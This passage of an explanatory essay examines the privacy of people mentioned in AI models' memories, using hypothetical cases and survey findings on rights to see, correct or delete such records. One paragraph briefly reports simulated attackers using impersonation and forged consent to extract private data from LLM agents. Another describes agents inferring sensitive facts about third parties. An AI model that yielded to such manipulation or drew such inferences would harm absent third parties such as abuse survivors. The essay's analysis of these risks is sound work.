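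In a general notice for people without accounts, Meta explains that when users turn on contact uploading, it collects names, phone numbers and email addresses from their address books daily. Meta also explains how to object, and that it may keep some information for legal or safety reasons even after a request to erase it. A similar page from an AI company wouldn't expose Maya, but it wouldn't tell Priya about her own record.

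A request not to be remembered is risky because the company has to store it. Maya might also notice that her assistant keeps forgetting her brother and realise that he asked for this.

A right of reply can work when everyone can read the memory. *SEAM* (2026) describes a shared memory that 46 people on one campus used for two weeks. The system turned their posts into pages about people, places and events, which members could read and comment on. A background process later acted on the comments. Members also sent 155 follow-up messages under the system's answers. About a quarter of these corrected something, such as a pet rat mistaken for a cat, or added to the original post.

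The same study shows why people need a way to reply. Some participants playfully asked the system to put outlandish claims on another member's page, and it did, recording that a member had made them. But the participants knew others could read the memory they were posting to. Priya can't answer Maya's accusation without seeing what Maya wrote privately. She could instead submit a general statement, such as "a committee decides promotions", for the company to attach to any record about her. But a violent former partner could use the same process to tell a survivor's assistant that she is a liar.

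Correction would help Priya less, because the company has no way to check her motives.

People are divided over how far such rights should go. Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues surveyed 463 people in Germany and the Netherlands about address books. They asked whether providers should have to let people control what others store about them:

| Proposed right | Respondents who agreed |
|---|---|
| Prevent others from storing information | 46% |
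| Have stored information deleted | 48% |
| See stored information | 45% |
| Correct mistakes | 41% |

Many others were neutral, so these figures don't mean that most people objected. When respondents imagined a dashboard for exercising these rights, they disagreed over whether deletion should require the user's consent. Support might well be lower for letting Priya read what Maya says about her, since private complaints are more personal than contact details.

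### When the person asking is dangerous

Suppose a woman has left a violent partner and told her AI assistant what he did. He writes to the company to ask what information it holds about him, and correctly gives his full name, her name and the email address she has used for years.

In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that simulated attackers moved from direct requests to impersonation and forged consent, while the defences developed into strict identity checks. Such checks can stop an impostor, but this man would pass them because he is who he claims to be.

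Suppose a woman has told an assistant about a man's violence, and he asks the company whether it has a record about him. A copy of the record would show him what she has said, and perhaps where she is living. Even a "yes" would tell him that she has been talking about him, and a recent date on the record could suggest that she is preparing a court case. If he asked the company to forget him instead, she might lose her account of the violence and not notice until she needed it.

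Daniel's request could look almost identical. Both men would be telling the truth, naming the account of a woman close to them, and asking about sensitive information. The company can't reliably tell from their letters which request is safe to grant.

The company could ask the account holder whether to grant the request. Maya would probably agree to delete Daniel's diagnosis. The survivor could refuse, and she would know that her former partner was looking for information. But he might see the company's message if he still had access to her account. The company would also have to give him the same answer whether she refused or it had no record. Daniel would gain little that he couldn't get by asking Maya himself, unless they no longer speak.

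A safer request would restrict the company but let the user keep the records, much as Alice can keep John's birthday on her phone. Daniel could object to the company training models on records about him or letting its staff read them, and Maya's assistant could still use them to help her. If the violent man made the same request, the survivor would lose nothing. The company would still have to find the records, though, unless it applied the restriction to everyone its users mention.

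### Letting others act for the absent person

Such a default would protect Daniel without anyone contacting him. Maya or her assistant could also protect him by leaving out his diagnosis or storing only what she needs. Neither approach requires anyone to notify Priya, search other users' memories for her or check her passport. Both also protect people who are unlikely ever to make a request, such as small children or a friend who doesn't know that assistants keep notes. They can work before the company stores anything, whereas a request usually comes afterwards.

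Lawmakers have considered a similar approach to email. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025), which discusses an older EU proposal, gives an example in which Alice and Bob both allow their email provider to analyse their messages. Alice then writes to Bob about Carol, who has not consented. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU watchdog, recommended a rule that processing based on users' consent must not harm the rights of people like Carol. A provider would have to follow this rule even if it never contacted her.

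Consent is even harder to get when an assistant infers the information itself. Kim and Lee's *Your Permission Leaks My Data* (2026), presented at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, examines this problem in AI agents. As Chen and colleagues describe the problem, an agent with access to someone's messages, email, calendar and documents can combine scattered details into sensitive conclusions about people that person knows. If Maya grants that access, the agent may infer that Nora is pregnant. To ask for Nora's consent, the agent would first have to make the inference and then tell her about it.

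Chen and colleagues link this paper and another to a proposal for limiting an agent to the information its current task needs and accounting for what separate facts reveal together. An assistant could do this for Nora without contacting her. But the proposal is a direction for future work, so it isn't yet clear how well it would protect her.

**The user as protector.** Maya can often judge what Daniel would mind, because she knows him and cares about him. She would represent Priya poorly, because she suspects Priya of holding her back. Users may also fail to act on their concern for others. Nine in ten of the German and Dutch respondents had let at least one phone app read their address book.

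In a second study, Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues asked 459 Google Contacts users in the United States either to share statistics from their address books automatically or to answer questions by hand. Those who granted access cared less about their own privacy, scoring 5.6 on a seven-point scale against 6.2 for those who answered by hand. The two groups didn't differ noticeably in how much they valued other people's privacy, though a few who refused said that their contacts hadn't agreed to share anything.

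One careful user isn't enough to protect someone's privacy either. In the address books the researchers could examine, only 3.6% of entries on average included a birthday. But if 50 people each had a 3.6% chance of storing John's birthday, the company would have a better than 80% chance of getting it from at least one of them. Similarly, even if Maya said nothing about Daniel, a cousin who knows about his illness could mention it to another assistant.

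**The assistant and the company.** An assistant has no grudge against Priya, but the models that Hussain and colleagues tested often failed to identify everyone a disclosure would affect. Company defaults don't depend on Maya's goodwill or on the model recognizing that a disclosure would affect Priya. But the company may have a commercial reason to choose defaults that store more information.

The serious objection to all three is that nobody is accountable to the absent person. If Maya or her assistant misjudges what Daniel would accept, or the company weakens its defaults, he may never find out and so be unable to complain. He also can't choose someone else to protect him. Chen and colleagues raise a related doubt about wearable AI, where guidance may rely on wearers to alert the people around them, much as camera makers rely on owners to do.

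Outside testing could partly answer the objection. Auditors could open accounts, mention made-up brothers and managers, and check what the assistants kept and revealed, much as the two researchers planted their addresses in each other's accounts. If companies had to publish the results and fix the failures, they would at least be accountable to mentioned people as a group.

Individual complaints need a different mechanism. Some respondents in the address-book survey wanted a government or an independent body to run the dashboard. A similar body for assistant memory might need a searchable index of who talks about whom, which would be a serious privacy risk.

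A regulator could instead examine only the account that Daniel named, order the company to delete anything it had no right to keep, and tell him only that it had checked. The survivor's former partner would get the same reply whatever the regulator found. The regulator would need to protect the survivor's evidence from deletion, and Daniel would have to trust its judgement without seeing what Maya had written.
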